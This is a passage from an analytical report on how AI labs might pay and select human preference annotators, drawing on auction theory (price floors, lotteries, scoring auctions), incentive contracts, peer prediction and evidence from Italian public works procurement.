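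But this balance holds only at a cost of $1.00. At a cost of $0.90, the "careful" offer is worth $0.36 and the other $0.35, so careless people will claim to be careful. At $1.10, the offers are worth $0.24 and $0.25, so careful people will claim to be careless. The offers therefore sort people by cost, not care. Lopomo and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any set of offers, apart from isolated ties.

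Even if annotators with higher costs tend to be more careful, the lab can't hire them more often than annotators with lower costs. If it did, a low-cost annotator could claim to have a high cost and get more work at a rate well above her actual cost. The most the lab can do for high-cost annotators is give them an equal chance of being hired, as a lottery does.

### Where to set the floor

To choose a floor, the buyer compares suppliers by their virtual surplus. This is the average value of suppliers with cost c, minus the virtual cost that appeared in the optimal auction of Bhat and colleagues:

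w(c) = v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c)

As before, F(c)/f(c) accounts for the extra pay that lower-cost suppliers receive. The buyer's expected gain equals the average virtual surplus, w, of the suppliers it hires. If w falls as cost rises, the buyer wants the cheapest supplier, and an ordinary auction is best. If w always rises with cost, the buyer would prefer the most expensive supplier but can't favour them, so it holds a lottery among all suppliers.

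Lopomo and colleagues prove that the lowball lottery auction is best if w has a single peak. The best floor is the highest price p that satisfies

w(p) ≥ the average of w(c) for suppliers with costs up to p

Raising the floor a little brings suppliers with slightly higher costs into the lottery. This helps the buyer as long as those suppliers are worth more to the buyer than the average supplier already in it. If the buyer also sets a maximum price, it should be the cost above which w is no longer positive.

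Their worked example has two suppliers, with costs that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is

v(c) = 4c − 2c²

A supplier with a cost of 0 provides nothing of value, one with a cost of 0.5 provides 1.5, and one with a cost of 1 provides 2. Quality therefore rises fastest among the cheapest suppliers. F(c)/f(c) equals c for these costs, so the virtual surplus is

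w(c) = 4c − 2c² − c − c = 2c − 2c²

It rises until c = 1/2 and then falls. Its average between 0 and p is p − (2/3)p². The best floor is the point where this average equals w(p):

2p − 2p² = p − (2/3)p²

p = 3/4

With a floor of p, the buyer's expected gain is 1/3 + p³(1 − p)/3. The table compares the best floor with the two extremes.

| | Plain auction | Floor of 0.75 | Pure lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
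| Value to the buyer | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Pay | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Buyer's gain | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Supplier's profit | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total gain | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The floor raises the buyer's gain by about 10%. The buyer does equally well from the plain auction and the pure lottery, because the lottery's better quality is worth exactly what it adds to the price. The pure lottery is best for society. Higher pay is a loss to the buyer but only a transfer within society, so under common assumptions about costs, the buyer prefers a floor at or below the socially best one.

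The advantage of a floor grows with the number of bidders. When the number of suppliers rises from two to ten, the buyer's gain from a plain auction falls from 0.33 to 0.15, because the winner is usually one of the worst. With a floor of 0.75, the gain rises slightly, from 0.368 to 0.375. The best floor doesn't depend on how many suppliers bid. With ten suppliers, at least two will have costs below 0.75 in all but about 3 auctions in 100,000, so the buyer is in effect offering a fixed price and choosing at random among the suppliers who accept it.

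### A test on Italian contracts

Lopomo and colleagues also estimated what a floor might have been worth to the Italian government, which had awarded a set of public contracts to the lowest bidder. They combined an earlier estimate of firms' costs with records of the winners' delays and cost overruns. If a firm's cost completely determined its delays and overruns, the best floor would have raised the government's surplus by 15%. The gain would have been around 2.5% if the link were about half as strong, and an ordinary auction would have been best if there were no link.

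According to Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You’re Concerned about Quality* (2024), the government would have paid a little more at first but later saved money on delays and overruns. Persico, one of the three economists, said in the article that "even modest savings make a difference" over many large contracts.

The 15% gain results from an assumption about the link between cost and quality, which the data don't reveal. Lopomo and colleagues built their model so that a link of any strength would reproduce the winners' recorded delays and overruns. They also assumed that a 1% delay costs the government as much as a 1% overrun. They chose the basic value of a completed contract, and a higher value would make the same gain a smaller percentage. They present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not as policy advice. It leaves out collusion and any effect a floor would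 have on which firms bid.

### Banning bids in the middle

A price floor is useful when the quality problem is worst among the cheapest suppliers. Kun Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, considers cases where it is worst among other suppliers, and finds that the best procedure is generally a second-price auction that bans certain ranges of bids. Suppliers whose costs fall in a banned range round up to the next permitted bid, so they tie, and the buyer draws lots among them. Floors and pure lotteries are both special cases of this auction, since a floor bans the lowest bids and a pure lottery bans every bid but one.

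In one of Kun Zhang's examples, two suppliers sell machines. More expensive machines last longer, and the buyer earns money until the machine breaks. Value rises slowly among cheap machines and steeply among expensive ones, so competition does the most harm among the most expensive machines. The best rule allows bids between 0 and 0.346, or a bid of exactly 1. The buyer gains 0.448 on average under this rule, compared with 0.413 from a plain auction and 0.394 from a lottery. A floor price would not improve on the plain auction.

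The gap between permitted bids tempts suppliers to bid at its lower end instead of its upper end. Suppose a supplier has a cost of 0.6 and his rival bids 1. If he also bids 1, he has a 50% chance of earning a profit of 0.4, so his expected profit is 0.2. If he bids 0.346, he wins for certain, and the usual second-price rule would give him a profit of 0.4. The auction therefore pays him only 0.673 in this case, which reduces his profit to 0.073, less than he would expect from bidding 1.

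Kun Zhang also shows that the lottery that is best for society can lose the buyer money. In another example, a randomly chosen supplier provides an average value of 0.9125, but the buyer has to pay 1 for every supplier to accept, so a lab acting in its own interest would never choose that lottery.

Annotators might resemble the machines if most non-experts were about equally reliable and a few expensive specialists were far better. But a single published rate is easier to run, because otherwise the lab would need to know the shape of v(c) over its whole range and explain to annotators why they may ask for $0.30 or $1.00 but not $0.60.

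### A published rate and a random draw

A lab with many applicants could closely approximate a lowball lottery without running an auction. It would publish a rate per label, ask who accepts it, and choose at random from the qualified people who do. Vendors already post rates, so the lab would only have to add the random draw and avoid cutting the rate when many people apply.

*Involuntary unemployment and worker self-selection* (1988) analyses a firm that hires many workers and knows nothing about any individual, but expects workers who demand higher pay to be more able on average. If the wage that buys the most ability per dollar is above the lowest wage any worker would accept, the firm's best policy is to pay everyone the same wage and ration jobs when demand for its product is low. For a lab in that position, having many applicants is not a reason to cut pay.

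Whether a lab is in that position depends on how much the higher rate improves quality. In the invented results for the pilot described earlier, people who accepted $0.60 a label had an average reliability of 0.60, and people who accepted $1.50 averaged 0.70. Suppose a fully reliable label is worth V dollars and value is proportional to the square of reliability. The higher rate then raises the value of a label from about 0.36V to 0.49V. That extra 0.13V costs $0.90, so the higher rate is worth paying only if V is above about $6.90. If V is $4, as in the scoring examples, the lab should pay $0.60 and accept the less reliable labels.

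The lab may also have to pay more just to hire enough people. If 1,000 people apply and 20% of them would accept $0.60, the lab can hire 200 at that rate. If it needs 500, it has to raise the rate even if quality doesn't improve. A lottery matters only when the rate attracts more people than the lab needs.

A single rate can also exclude annotators who would be worth their pay. In Herbst's model of competing employers, a worker gets a fixed-wage job only if the lowest pay they would accept is no higher than the average value of workers on fixed wages. Suppose a specialist would accept $2.50 per label and each of her labels is worth $3.00. If the average label from everyone who would accept $2.50 is worth $2.00, a lab can't profitably offer that rate, and she goes unhired. Lowering the rate drives out the most productive of the remaining workers, which reduces the average further.

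A lab that hires in several countries or fields will probably need several pay rates. Lopomo and colleagues computed the best auction for two suppliers who differ. When one supplier's quality depended less on its cost, the buyer did best to choose that supplier outright whenever both had low costs. Similarly, a lab should favour the group whose cheap members are more reliable, rather than enter everyone in one lottery.

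If the lab doesn't know v(c) for any group, it can't calculate a floor. *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) describes a "third-price lottery" that doesn't need one. The buyer picks one of the two lowest bidders at random and pays the winner the third-lowest bid. With Ada, Ben and Carla, the lab would hire Ada or Ben at $2.00. The lottery gives little protection if there are several bad applicants, since two people who click without reading could take both places in the draw.

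When a lab buys through a vendor, the minimum has to apply to what annotators receive, as Anthropic's hourly minimum does. Otherwise the vendor could keep the extra money, and the higher price might not attract any additional careful annotators.

### How annotators could respond

The lowball lottery changes who gets the work, but the theory assumes that the price doesn't affect how well any particular supplier does it. Lopomo and colleagues contrast their model with one by Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk, in which a supplier who wins at too low a price may go bankrupt instead of finishing the job. A price floor is never optimal in that model. The buyer may still want to choose at random, but among the least aggressive bidders, which it can do by setting a maximum price.

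A higher rate per label can make skimming more tempting to annotators. If careful reading takes three minutes and skimming takes one, skimming adds $24 to hourly earnings at $0.60 a label and $60 at $1.50. The lab can keep this gain from growing with the rate by giving each winner a fixed batch. Skimming a batch of 100 comparisons saves 200 minutes at any rate, so annotators are still tempted to skim, but a higher rate no longer adds to the temptation.

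*Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2017) shows that a buyer who holds repeated auctions can use its maximum price to get suppliers to provide quality that a court could not verify. To apply this, a lab would still need to find out at some point whether the labels were good.

Lotteries also give people a reason to enter more than once. Estache and colleagues report that when Bangladesh used lotteries to award small public contracts, larger bidders created extra firms to improve their odds. Annotators could do the same with extra accounts. If 90 careful people open one account each and 10 careless people open ten each, the careless people hold 100 of the 190 accounts, and the chance that one of them wins a given draw rises from 10% to 53%. A lab that holds draws therefore has to check applicants' identities.

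Lottery winners may also pass the work to someone else. Estache and colleagues point out that this can be efficient in public works, because a high-cost firm that wins can subcontract the job to the most efficient firm and keep the difference. With preference labels, it could defeat the purpose of the lottery. An annotator who wins a batch at $1.50 a label could rent out the account to someone who will click for $0.10, or paste the comparisons into a chatbot. The lab would then pay the rate for careful work and get the kind of work it was trying to avoid.

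Studies of real lotteries have so far produced little evidence on quality. Uruguay and Ecuador have both used lotteries on a large scale to award small public works contracts among pre-qualified firms. In Ecuador, winning firms grew at first, but the growth didn't last. Political connections had no effect on who won the random draws there, although they did help firms win contracts that officials awarded at their own discretion. These studies did not measure whether the lotteries produced better roads or buildings than auctions would have.

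### Choosing between a floor and a scoring auction

Lopomo and colleagues note that a buyer who can write quality into the contract should use a scoring rule. Labs are usually somewhere between that case and knowing nothing about quality.

Even an imperfect test can greatly reduce the need for a price floor. Suppose half of the cheap applicants are careful, with a reliability η of 0.9, and half click almost at random, with a reliability of 0.1. All the expensive applicants are careful. If a label is worth $4η², careful labels are worth $3.24 each and careless ones $0.04. The average cheap applicant's labels are then worth $1.64 each, so it would be worth paying an expensive applicant up to $1.60 more per label. Now suppose the lab uses a test that screens out nine out of ten careless applicants. Out of 100 cheap applicants, 50 careful and 5 careless ones pass, and their labels are worth an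 average of $2.95. An expensive applicant's labels are now worth only $0.29 more each. A lab should measure the link between cost and reliability among applicants who pass its test, not among all applicants.

A test helps much less against people who can fake a high score. In the scoring example, Elena, Farid and Grace had costs of $2.00, $1.20 and $0.80. We now add the chatbot copier, who has a near-perfect test score and a cost of $0.05, and assume his labels are worth nothing extra to the lab. The table gives the lab's average gain or loss per label.

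| How the lab hires | Without the copier | With the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Price-only auction | $0.24 | −$0.80 |
| Scoring auction | $0.76 | −$2.76 |
| Random draw at $2.00 | $0.21 | −$0.34 |
| Random draw at $1.20 (Elena declines) | $0.50 | −$0.07 |

The scoring auction is the best choice if the test scores are genuine. If they aren't, it is by far the worst, because it selects the person with the most convincing fake score and pays them the most. With these numbers, it beats the $2.00 draw only if the chance of an undetected copier in the pool is below about 18%, and the $1.20 draw only if that chance is below about 9%. The $2.00 draw may be the fairer comparison, because the lab would need to know people's costs fairly well to choose a rate as good as $1.20.

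Copying becomes a bigger problem for the scoring auction as more people apply. If one person in 20 copies, a pool of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one copier, and one is enough to win. In a random draw, a copier's chance of winning shrinks as more honest people apply.

A scoring auction therefore suits work that the lab can check well and keep checking after hiring, such as comparisons of technical answers that experts can verify. For ordinary comparisons, where a test catches little besides random clicking, a pass mark followed by a published rate and a random draw is safer. If the lab can't check the work at all, it has to rely on what it knows about v(c). If reliability doesn't rise with cost, it should use a plain price auction, which at least saves money.

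A lab could also randomize the weights in a scoring auction. Estache and colleagues suggest this for public buyers who worry that firms will try to influence the scoring formula. The buyer sets limits on each criterion's weight and draws the weights at random within those limits, so firms have less reason to concentrate on one imperfect measure. A lab could randomize the weights on gold questions, repeated comparisons and agreement with experts in the same way. This would make it riskier for an annotator to rely on a trick that beats only one of the checks, such as always choosing the longer response. It would do little to stop someone who copies the answers of a chatbot good enough to pass all of them.

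## Bonuses, contract menus and track records

An auction or a lottery decides who gets the work but gives the winner no reason to keep reading the responses carefully. The lab will pay the same for labels made by skimming as for careful ones unless pay, or the prospect of more work, depends on later checks.

### Paying on the results of a check

Liu and colleagues, who proposed checking annotators with repeated comparisons, also model how a lab should turn checks into pay. The annotator chooses a reliability η, and the lab pays according to the results of n checks. The annotator's net benefit is

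G(pay) − E(η)

G is the satisfaction that money brings. It rises more slowly as pay grows, so annotators are risk-averse and prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $0 or $200. E is the cost of effort, which rises faster as η approaches 1. The lab gets the value of the labels minus the pay.

If the lab could see η, it would pay a fixed sum for the level of care it wanted. Liu and colleagues take this as the ideal and ask how much the lab loses when it sees only the results of noisy checks. Most of the loss is extra pay, because a careful annotator can fail a check through bad luck and wants compensation for that risk.

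They compare two simple contracts. A pass-or-fail bonus adds a fixed sum to base pay if enough checks succeed. Linear pay rises steadily with the share of checks that succeed. As the number of checks grows, the lab's loss shrinks at these rates:

pass-or-fail bonus: 1/√(I n log n)

linear pay: 1/(I n)

I is the information in one check,

I = c²/(1 − c²η²)

where η is the care the lab wants and c is κ for expert checks or 1 − δ for repeated comparisons. No contract of any kind can make the loss shrink faster than 1/(In). Going from 50 checks to 500 cuts the loss tenfold under linear pay, but only about fourfold under a bonus.

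The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort to it. An annotator far above the pass mark gains almost nothing from extra care, so they take less care until failure becomes a real risk. A larger sample measures η more precisely, but it also lets annotators work closer to the mark.

The rates show only how fast the loss falls. In one of Liu and colleagues' numerical examples, if the unit of money is $1,000, a batch from a fully reliable annotator is worth $500 to the lab. At the ideal η of 0.94, the lab pays $175 and gains $303. The table gives the lab's approximate loss per batch when it has to use checks to get the same care. For expert checks, the table uses κ = 0.26, the value for Anthropic's dataset if its annotators were fully reliable.

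| Contract and type of check | 50 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pay, repeated comparisons | $0.25 | $0.02 |
| Bonus, repeated comparisons | $0.80 | $0.27 |
| Linear pay, expert checks | $23 | $2.30 |

With repeated comparisons, 50 checks are plenty under either contract. The type of check matters far more than the type of contract, because one repeat provides as much information here as about 90 expert checks. With 50 expert checks, a careful annotator's pay would typically vary by about $210 either side of an average just under $200. These figures assume that annotators can pass only by being careful, so they don't hold for one who always picks the longer response.

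Linear pay also requires fines, which is a practical problem. In the example with repeated comparisons, the lab pays $826 times the share of matching answers, minus $620. A careful annotator matches 96% of the time and earns $175. Someone who tosses a coin matches half the time and would owe the lab $207. Liu and colleagues' calculations allow negative pay, but a lab would have trouble collecting it.

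If the lab can't fine annotators, linear pay starts from zero at 50% matches, and getting the same care would cost more than the labels are worth. The lab's best option with linear pay is then a reliability of about 0.5, which earns it $188. A bonus of $204 for matching on at least 46 of 50 repeats, and nothing otherwise, still produces η = 0.94 and earns the lab about $280. Faster convergence is therefore a poor reason to choose linear pay. A mixed scheme that pays nothing up to 75% matches and about $8 for each percentage point above that should do better than either. If the lab guarantees an hourly minimum, as Anthropic does, it has to pay any of these rewards on top of that minimum.

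Liu, Cai and colleagues find the same slow rate for bonuses based on a much wider range of tests. But they think pass marks give the lab clearer control over how careful annotators will be. Their Prolific trial doesn't show that a bonus improves preference labels, because all 90 annotators could earn one. The closest evidence is still Herbst's typing experiment, in which choosing a fixed payment over a piece rate reduced effort.

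### Letting annotators choose their contract

A lab can also offer several contracts and let annotators sort themselves. Suppose it checks every label and offers a choice between a flat $0.80 a label and $0.20 a label plus $0.80 for each passed check. The second contract pays more on average to anyone who passes more than 75% of checks. Someone who passes 90% expects $0.92 a label from it and takes it, while someone who passes 60% expects only $0.68 and takes the flat rate.

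A bonus can separate careful people from careless ones with the same cost, because careful people expect to earn more from it. The offers in the previous section could not do this, because each offer was worth the same to both kinds of people. This is standard contract theory, but nobody appears to have tested such a menu on preference annotators.

The menu works only if the checks are informative. With gold questions, a 75% pass rate corresponds to a reliability of 0.5. With expert checks at κ = 0.26, even a perfectly reliable annotator passes only 63% of the time and earns $0.70 on average, so everyone who understands the offer takes the flat rate.

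Sorting annotators doesn't by itself make them worth hiring. The annotator who passes 60% of gold questions has η = 0.2. If a label is worth $4η², as in the scoring examples, the lab pays that person $0.80 for a label worth $0.16. The lab could stop hiring anyone who picks the flat rate, but once annotators realise this, the careless ones will choose the bonus contract and collect $0.68.

The bonus in this menu is also too small to change how people work. Raising a pass rate from 60% to 90% adds $0.24 a label, which pays for 29 seconds at $30 an hour. If careful reading takes two minutes longer than skimming, it costs the annotator an extra $1.00, and the bonus would have to be at least $3.33 per passed check to cover that. With no base pay, a careful annotator would then earn $3.00 a label and a skimmer $2.00, so most of the money would pay for checks that annotators could pass by skimming.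 A pass mark for the whole batch avoids much of this waste.

In practice, the lab would check only some of the labels and raise the reward for each check passed. For a batch of 100 labels, it might offer either $80 flat, or $20 plus $8 for each check passed out of ten. The average pay is the same as before, but someone who passes 90% of checks will earn less than $80 about 7% of the time. If a single check decided the whole $80 bonus, that person would earn only $20 one time in ten.

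Suppose an annotator's satisfaction rises with the square root of pay. With one check, they take the bonus only if they expect to pass at least 81% of the time. With ten checks, that threshold falls to just above 75%. People with rent due soon may be more cautious, so whether annotators choose a risky contract depends on their savings as well as their care. Some will also misjudge how often they pass. Low pay makes both problems worse, because the lab has less room to cut the base and the annotator has less to live on after an unlucky week.

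### Paying annotators for agreeing with each other

Peer prediction replaces the outside check with a comparison between annotators' reports. Its simplest form, output agreement, pays two people when they give the same answer. Waggoner and Chen (2013) cite the ESP game, in which two players see the same image and score points when they type the same word. The game collected labels for more than 100 million images.

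For preference labels, the method assumes that one person's honest judgement is evidence of another's. Suppose careful readers split 80 to 20 on every comparison, and the response most of them prefer is equally likely to come first or second. If Ada reads a pair and prefers the first response, the chance that Ben, another careful reader, does too is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If she doesn't read it, she would match him half the time on average. A payment of $1 per match gives her an average of $0.18 more for reading. If reading takes her two extra minutes and her time is worth $30 an hour, the payment would have to be about $5.56 per match to cover it.

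Ada's reward depends on how careful Ben is. If his reliability is only 0.5, her gain from reading halves to $0.09, and she may stop reading too, which would reduce his gain from reading. Both could also agree to always click on the first response and collect $1 a label.

This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which the answers reveal nothing but nobody gains by changing their own. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites proofs that peer prediction always has at least one. When two people answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their answers, one such equilibrium always pays more than honesty. The scheme could therefore lead otherwise honest annotators to answer dishonestly.

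Correlated agreement reduces the problem by taking the rate at which two people's labels match on the same comparison and subtracting the rate at which they match on different comparisons. Honest readers in the example average 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points per label, while two people who always click the first option score 1 − 1 = 0. At $5.56 a point, an honest reader would average $100 for a batch of 100 labels, though luck would typically move that by nearly $40 in either direction.

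But annotators can coordinate on something other than position. If they both pick the longer response, and it comes first half the time, they match on every shared comparison and on half of the unshared ones. They score 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest readers. The theory rules this out by assuming that an annotator's only information is their honest judgement, but annotators comparing two responses can also easily see which is longer.

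Ordinary multi-task methods also assume that the tasks are interchangeable, but one pair of responses may be much closer in quality than another. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes a payment rule for comparisons that uses three linked pairs. Suppose Ada says that response A beats response B. Other annotators compare a third response, C, with A and with B. Ada earns a bonus if C beats B and pays a penalty if C beats A. If her judgement is informative, B is probably the weaker response, so C is more likely to beat B than A. An annotator who always clicks the same side earns nothing on average.

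The method was tested on existing data about people's sushi preferences. It could suit labs that generate several responses to each prompt, as in UltraFeedback, but it would still reward annotators who all judge by length, because if A is longer than B, a third response, C, is also more likely to be longer than B than longer than A.

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, address the training of language models directly. In their model, annotators choose both how much effort to make and whether to report honestly. They define three properties for a good payment scheme:

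- "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility" concerns patterns in which people answer without informing themselves.
- "ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility" concerns whether honest reporting is an annotator's best response to the others.
- "Effort Competitiveness" concerns the reward for working harder.

They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. It is a promising design for pairwise labels, but without that proof a lab could not yet base its payments on it.

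Even when honest labeling earns the highest average score, converting scores into a bonus can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the lab compares each annotator with one random colleague over 50 pairs of responses and pays a bonus only if they match on at least 45. Two honest annotators who match 68% of the time have less than a one in a thousand chance of earning it. If one colleague in twenty always picks the first response, an annotator who does the same has a 5% chance of the bonus, despite a lower average score.

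Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, that honest reporting gives an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty then remains the best choice under any payment that rises with the score, even for annotators who dislike risk. They found that no existing method naturally provides this guarantee without strong assumptions. Their "enforced agreement" method does so when there are two possible answers, as with most preference labels.

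A lab also needs to know how often careful annotators agree before it can set the payment. If its estimate is too high, it will pay too little and nobody will read the responses. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) calculates the lowest payments that keep two people honest when these probabilities are known, then considers how to keep them honest when the buyer's estimates are missing or wrong. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen let the buyer adjust the reward over time when workers are equally skilled but differ in their cost of effort.

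Evidence that these payments make real people more honest is limited and generally weak. Participants struggle to understand many of the schemes, and a rule can't motivate someone who doesn't see how to earn more under it. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, concludes that gold questions and simple agreement checks are often more practical for preference labelling. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction without payments to evaluate and train language models when reliable supervision is unavailable.

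### Learning from repeated purchases

A lab that buys labels every week can also learn which annotators are reliable and send them more work. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses between trying unfamiliar slot machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. The lab learns how reliable a new annotator is by trying them, but it risks getting a bad batch of labels.

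Measuring an annotator's reliability precisely takes longer than a typical contract allows. With gold questions and a true reliability of 0.8, 50 checks give an estimate with a standard error of 0.085, and 500 checks reduce it to 0.027. If 5% of comparisons are checks and each comparison takes three minutes, 50 checks take 50 hours of work and 500 take 500 hours. The six-week contract that Lambert describes leaves about 240 hours of full-time work. In that time the lab can spot annotators who barely read, but it will struggle to tell a reliability of 0.8 from 0.85.

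Bidding makes learning harder. Suppose the lab hires whoever currently seems the best value, and Farid thinks a rival has been lucky in her first few checks. If he raises his price this week, she gets the work and, if he is right, the lab discovers she is less reliable than she looked. Farid can then charge more in later weeks, so his bid this week no longer reveals his cost.

Ignoring bids during testing prevents this but leads to high losses on large jobs. Jain and colleagues cite a randomised method whose losses grow only as fast as T^(1/2), where T is the number of tasks. With that method, a job 1,000 times larger has losses about 32 times as large, compared with 100 times when bids are ignored during testing. A simpler option is to publish a rate and take no bids. The lab can then move work toward better annotators without giving them a reason to misstate their costs. Annotators still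 have reason to work hardest while the lab is first assessing them, so recent checks should count for more than old ones.

Some annotators may also want to steer the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labellers can be strategic or ideologically motivated, and that methods that make honest labelling their best strategy can reduce the quality of the trained model. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Hao and Duan in which annotators misreport how strongly people prefer a response to shift the result in their favour, while the buyer tries to learn over time which annotator is most accurate. A track record could help against such manipulation, but it also gives an annotator with a good record more influence to abuse.

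### When a bad record can disappear

A track record encourages care only if losing it would cost the annotator enough money. Suppose an annotator labels 100 comparisons a week and makes a profit of $0.50 on each, after subtracting the value of the time spent reading carefully. If they expect the work to last another 20 weeks, keeping the job is worth $1,000 to them. Skimming would save them time worth $1.00 a label, or $100 this week. The threat of dismissal can deter them if the lab has at least a 10% chance of catching skimming each week.

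That calculation changes if the annotator can replace a lost account for $50. Dismissal then costs them less than the $100 they save, so even certain detection wouldn't deter them. Unpaid qualification tests make an account harder to replace. If the tests take twenty hours, as the television worker described, and the annotator values their time at $30 an hour, starting again costs them $600, and a 17% chance of detection would be enough to deter them. But honest newcomers have to take the tests too. Holding back part of the pay until the lab has finished its checks works in a similar way, and is hardest on people who can't wait for the money.

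Job insecurity weakens the incentive even for annotators who keep their accounts. If they expect a vendor to end their contracts and offer the same work at a lower rate, as Mercor did, they have less future income to protect. The same is true in the final week of any contract.

A good record creates a different risk, because the annotator who earned it can rent the account to someone else. The lab then trusts the renter because of the owner's past work. An owner who values future income has some reason to choose a careful renter, but one who is about to leave does not. Video interviews at hiring don't prevent account rental unless the vendor also checks later who is doing the work. A lab that buys labels through a vendor may not receive a stable identifier for each annotator, and without one it can't build track records.

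*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) shows how a buyer can learn which contracts to offer without track records. In each round of the model, the buyer offers a new worker, whom it can't identify, a contract that pays more for better results. The worker decides whether to accept and how hard to work, and the buyer sees only the result. The paper's algorithm tests groups of similar contracts, then splits the most promising groups into smaller ones. If checking quality is as hard as doing the work, the buyer can base the pay on gold questions.

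This approach still works when people reset their accounts, because it learns which contract suits the average newcomer. It also avoids fines, since payments can't fall below zero. But learning can be slow. In a moderately difficult case, a thousand times as many rounds reduces the average loss per round only about fivefold. The buyer also gives up the main benefit of knowing its annotators, which is sending the hardest comparisons to the people who judge them best.

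## What public contracting shows about price and quality

The case for scoring auctions, price floors and track records in preference labelling rests mostly on theory. Governments and utilities have long used similar rules to buy roads and repairs, and some have changed their rules in ways that let economists compare results under different rules. All the evidence in this section comes from those contracts.

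### Contracts that go to the average bid

A buyer that distrusts very low bids can stop them from winning. In an average-bid auction, the contract goes to the bidder whose price is closest to the average of all the bids, and the buyer pays that price. From 1998 to 2006, Italian law required a version of this rule for public works worth less than about €5 million. Those contracts totaled roughly €10 billion a year. Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, found similar rules in Chile, China, Japan, Switzerland and several other countries.

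Suppose a lab used the simplest version with ten annotators. Nine ask for $2.00 a label, and Ada, whose cost is $0.80, asks for $1.50. The average is $1.95, so Ada is $0.45 away from it and loses to one of the others, who are $0.05 away. Her low cost doesn't help her win, so she does best to ask for $2.00 like everyone else, which would give her a one in ten chance of a $1.20 profit.

The Italian rule was more complicated. It discarded the highest and lowest tenth of the prices, averaged the rest, then averaged the remaining prices that fell below that average. The winner was the bidder with the lowest price above the second average. Decarolis proves that if firms don't collude, the only equilibrium under this rule is for every firm to ask for the published maximum price. The buyer then draws lots among all the bidders and pays that maximum. In a lowball lottery, the buyer also draws lots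 at a set price, but it sets that price itself and bidders can't change it.

Bidders who work together can move the average bid. Suppose ten annotators ask for $2.00 and Ada controls five more accounts. She bids $1.50 from four of them and $1.86 from the fifth. The average falls to $1.86, and her fifth account is certain to win. Italian firms did this by coordinating with rivals or by creating firms only to submit more bids. A court case in Turin led to the conviction of 95 firms. In the 276 auctions presented to the court, an average of 30 out of 73 bidders belonged to colluding groups. The largest group made up 15% of the bidders and won 36% of the auctions.

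Decarolis estimated firms' costs from 1,013 road contracts awarded to the lowest acceptable bidder, then simulated average-bid auctions to measure the waste from choosing winners almost at random.

| Simulated average-bid auction | Extra cost of the winning firm | Auctions won by a costlier firm |
|---|---|---|
| The same seven firms, fair lottery | 43% | 86% |
| 73 firms, no collusion | 45% | 89% |
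| 73 firms, with collusion as in the Italian data | 16% | 66% |

Decarolis assumes that each colluding group gives the job to its cheapest member, so collusion reduces the waste in his analysis. He considers 16% a lower bound, since firms that enter lowest-price auctions are probably more efficient than those that enter average-bid auctions.

The waste depends on how much costs differ between firms, and annotators' costs differ a great deal. A lab that publishes a rate and draws lots will often pick someone whose time is expensive over someone who would have done the work for much less. The lab pays the same either way, so the loss falls on the cheaper annotators who were not picked.

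### Turin's switch to the lowest price

In January 2003, after the collusion case became public, the Municipality of Turin switched from average-bid auctions to awarding contracts to the lowest acceptable bid. The County of Turin followed two months later. The national government challenged the change in court, which kept other authorities from copying it until 2006. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis 2013) could therefore compare Turin with similar authorities that still used average-bid auctions. The comparison covers simple public works, mostly roadworks, with a maximum price between €300,000 and €5 million.

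Under the new rule, an authority's engineers could ask the lowest bidder to justify its price and could reject an offer that seemed too low to be credible. The authorities in a later sample did so in about 10% of their lowest-price auctions. Decarolis used the number of days between opening the bids and announcing the winner as a rough measure of how thoroughly each authority screened bids.

| Effect of the switch | Municipality | County |
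|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | Up by about 13% of the maximum price | Up by about 8% |
| Cost overruns | Up by about 6% of the maximum price | About a third of that, not statistically significant |
| Delays | Up by about 28% of the contract period | About a third of that, not statistically significant |
| Days taken to award the contract | Up by 24 to 34 | Up by 35 to 59 |

On a contract with a maximum price of €1 million, the Municipality saved about €130,000 on the winning bid but lost roughly €60,000 of that to overruns. Decarolis estimates that the switch still saved the two authorities about 8% of the maximum price in the end. Even the longest estimated increase in screening time would have cost only about €19,000 in engineers' labor.

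The switch added more screening time at the County than at the Municipality, and the County also had a smaller rise in discounts and less trouble afterwards. We would expect this if screening works, because firms have less reason to offer a low price when they know they will have to defend it. But two authorities are weak evidence, and even after the switch the County took fewer days on average than the Municipality, about 102 against 121. The County also differed in having a tighter budget, which made overruns harder to absorb, and in having roads as one of its few core duties.

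The evidence on discounts is also firmer than the evidence on performance. When Decarolis allowed each authority its own trend over time, the rise in discounts remained, but the effects on overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant. He had no data on the quality of the finished roads.

Later reforms showed that screening is hard on a small scale. From late 2008, Italy banned average-bid auctions for contracts above €1 million. Small authorities complained that they lacked the staff to check bids, and Milan that the delays threatened its preparations for the 2015 World Expo. The government lifted the ban in 2011, and even the County of Turin later went back to average-bid auctions to save time. Decarolis recommends a central office that screens bids for many authorities. A lab that buys only a few batches of labels a year has a similar problem, since it needs experts to check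 the work but can't keep them busy.

### Korea's move toward the average

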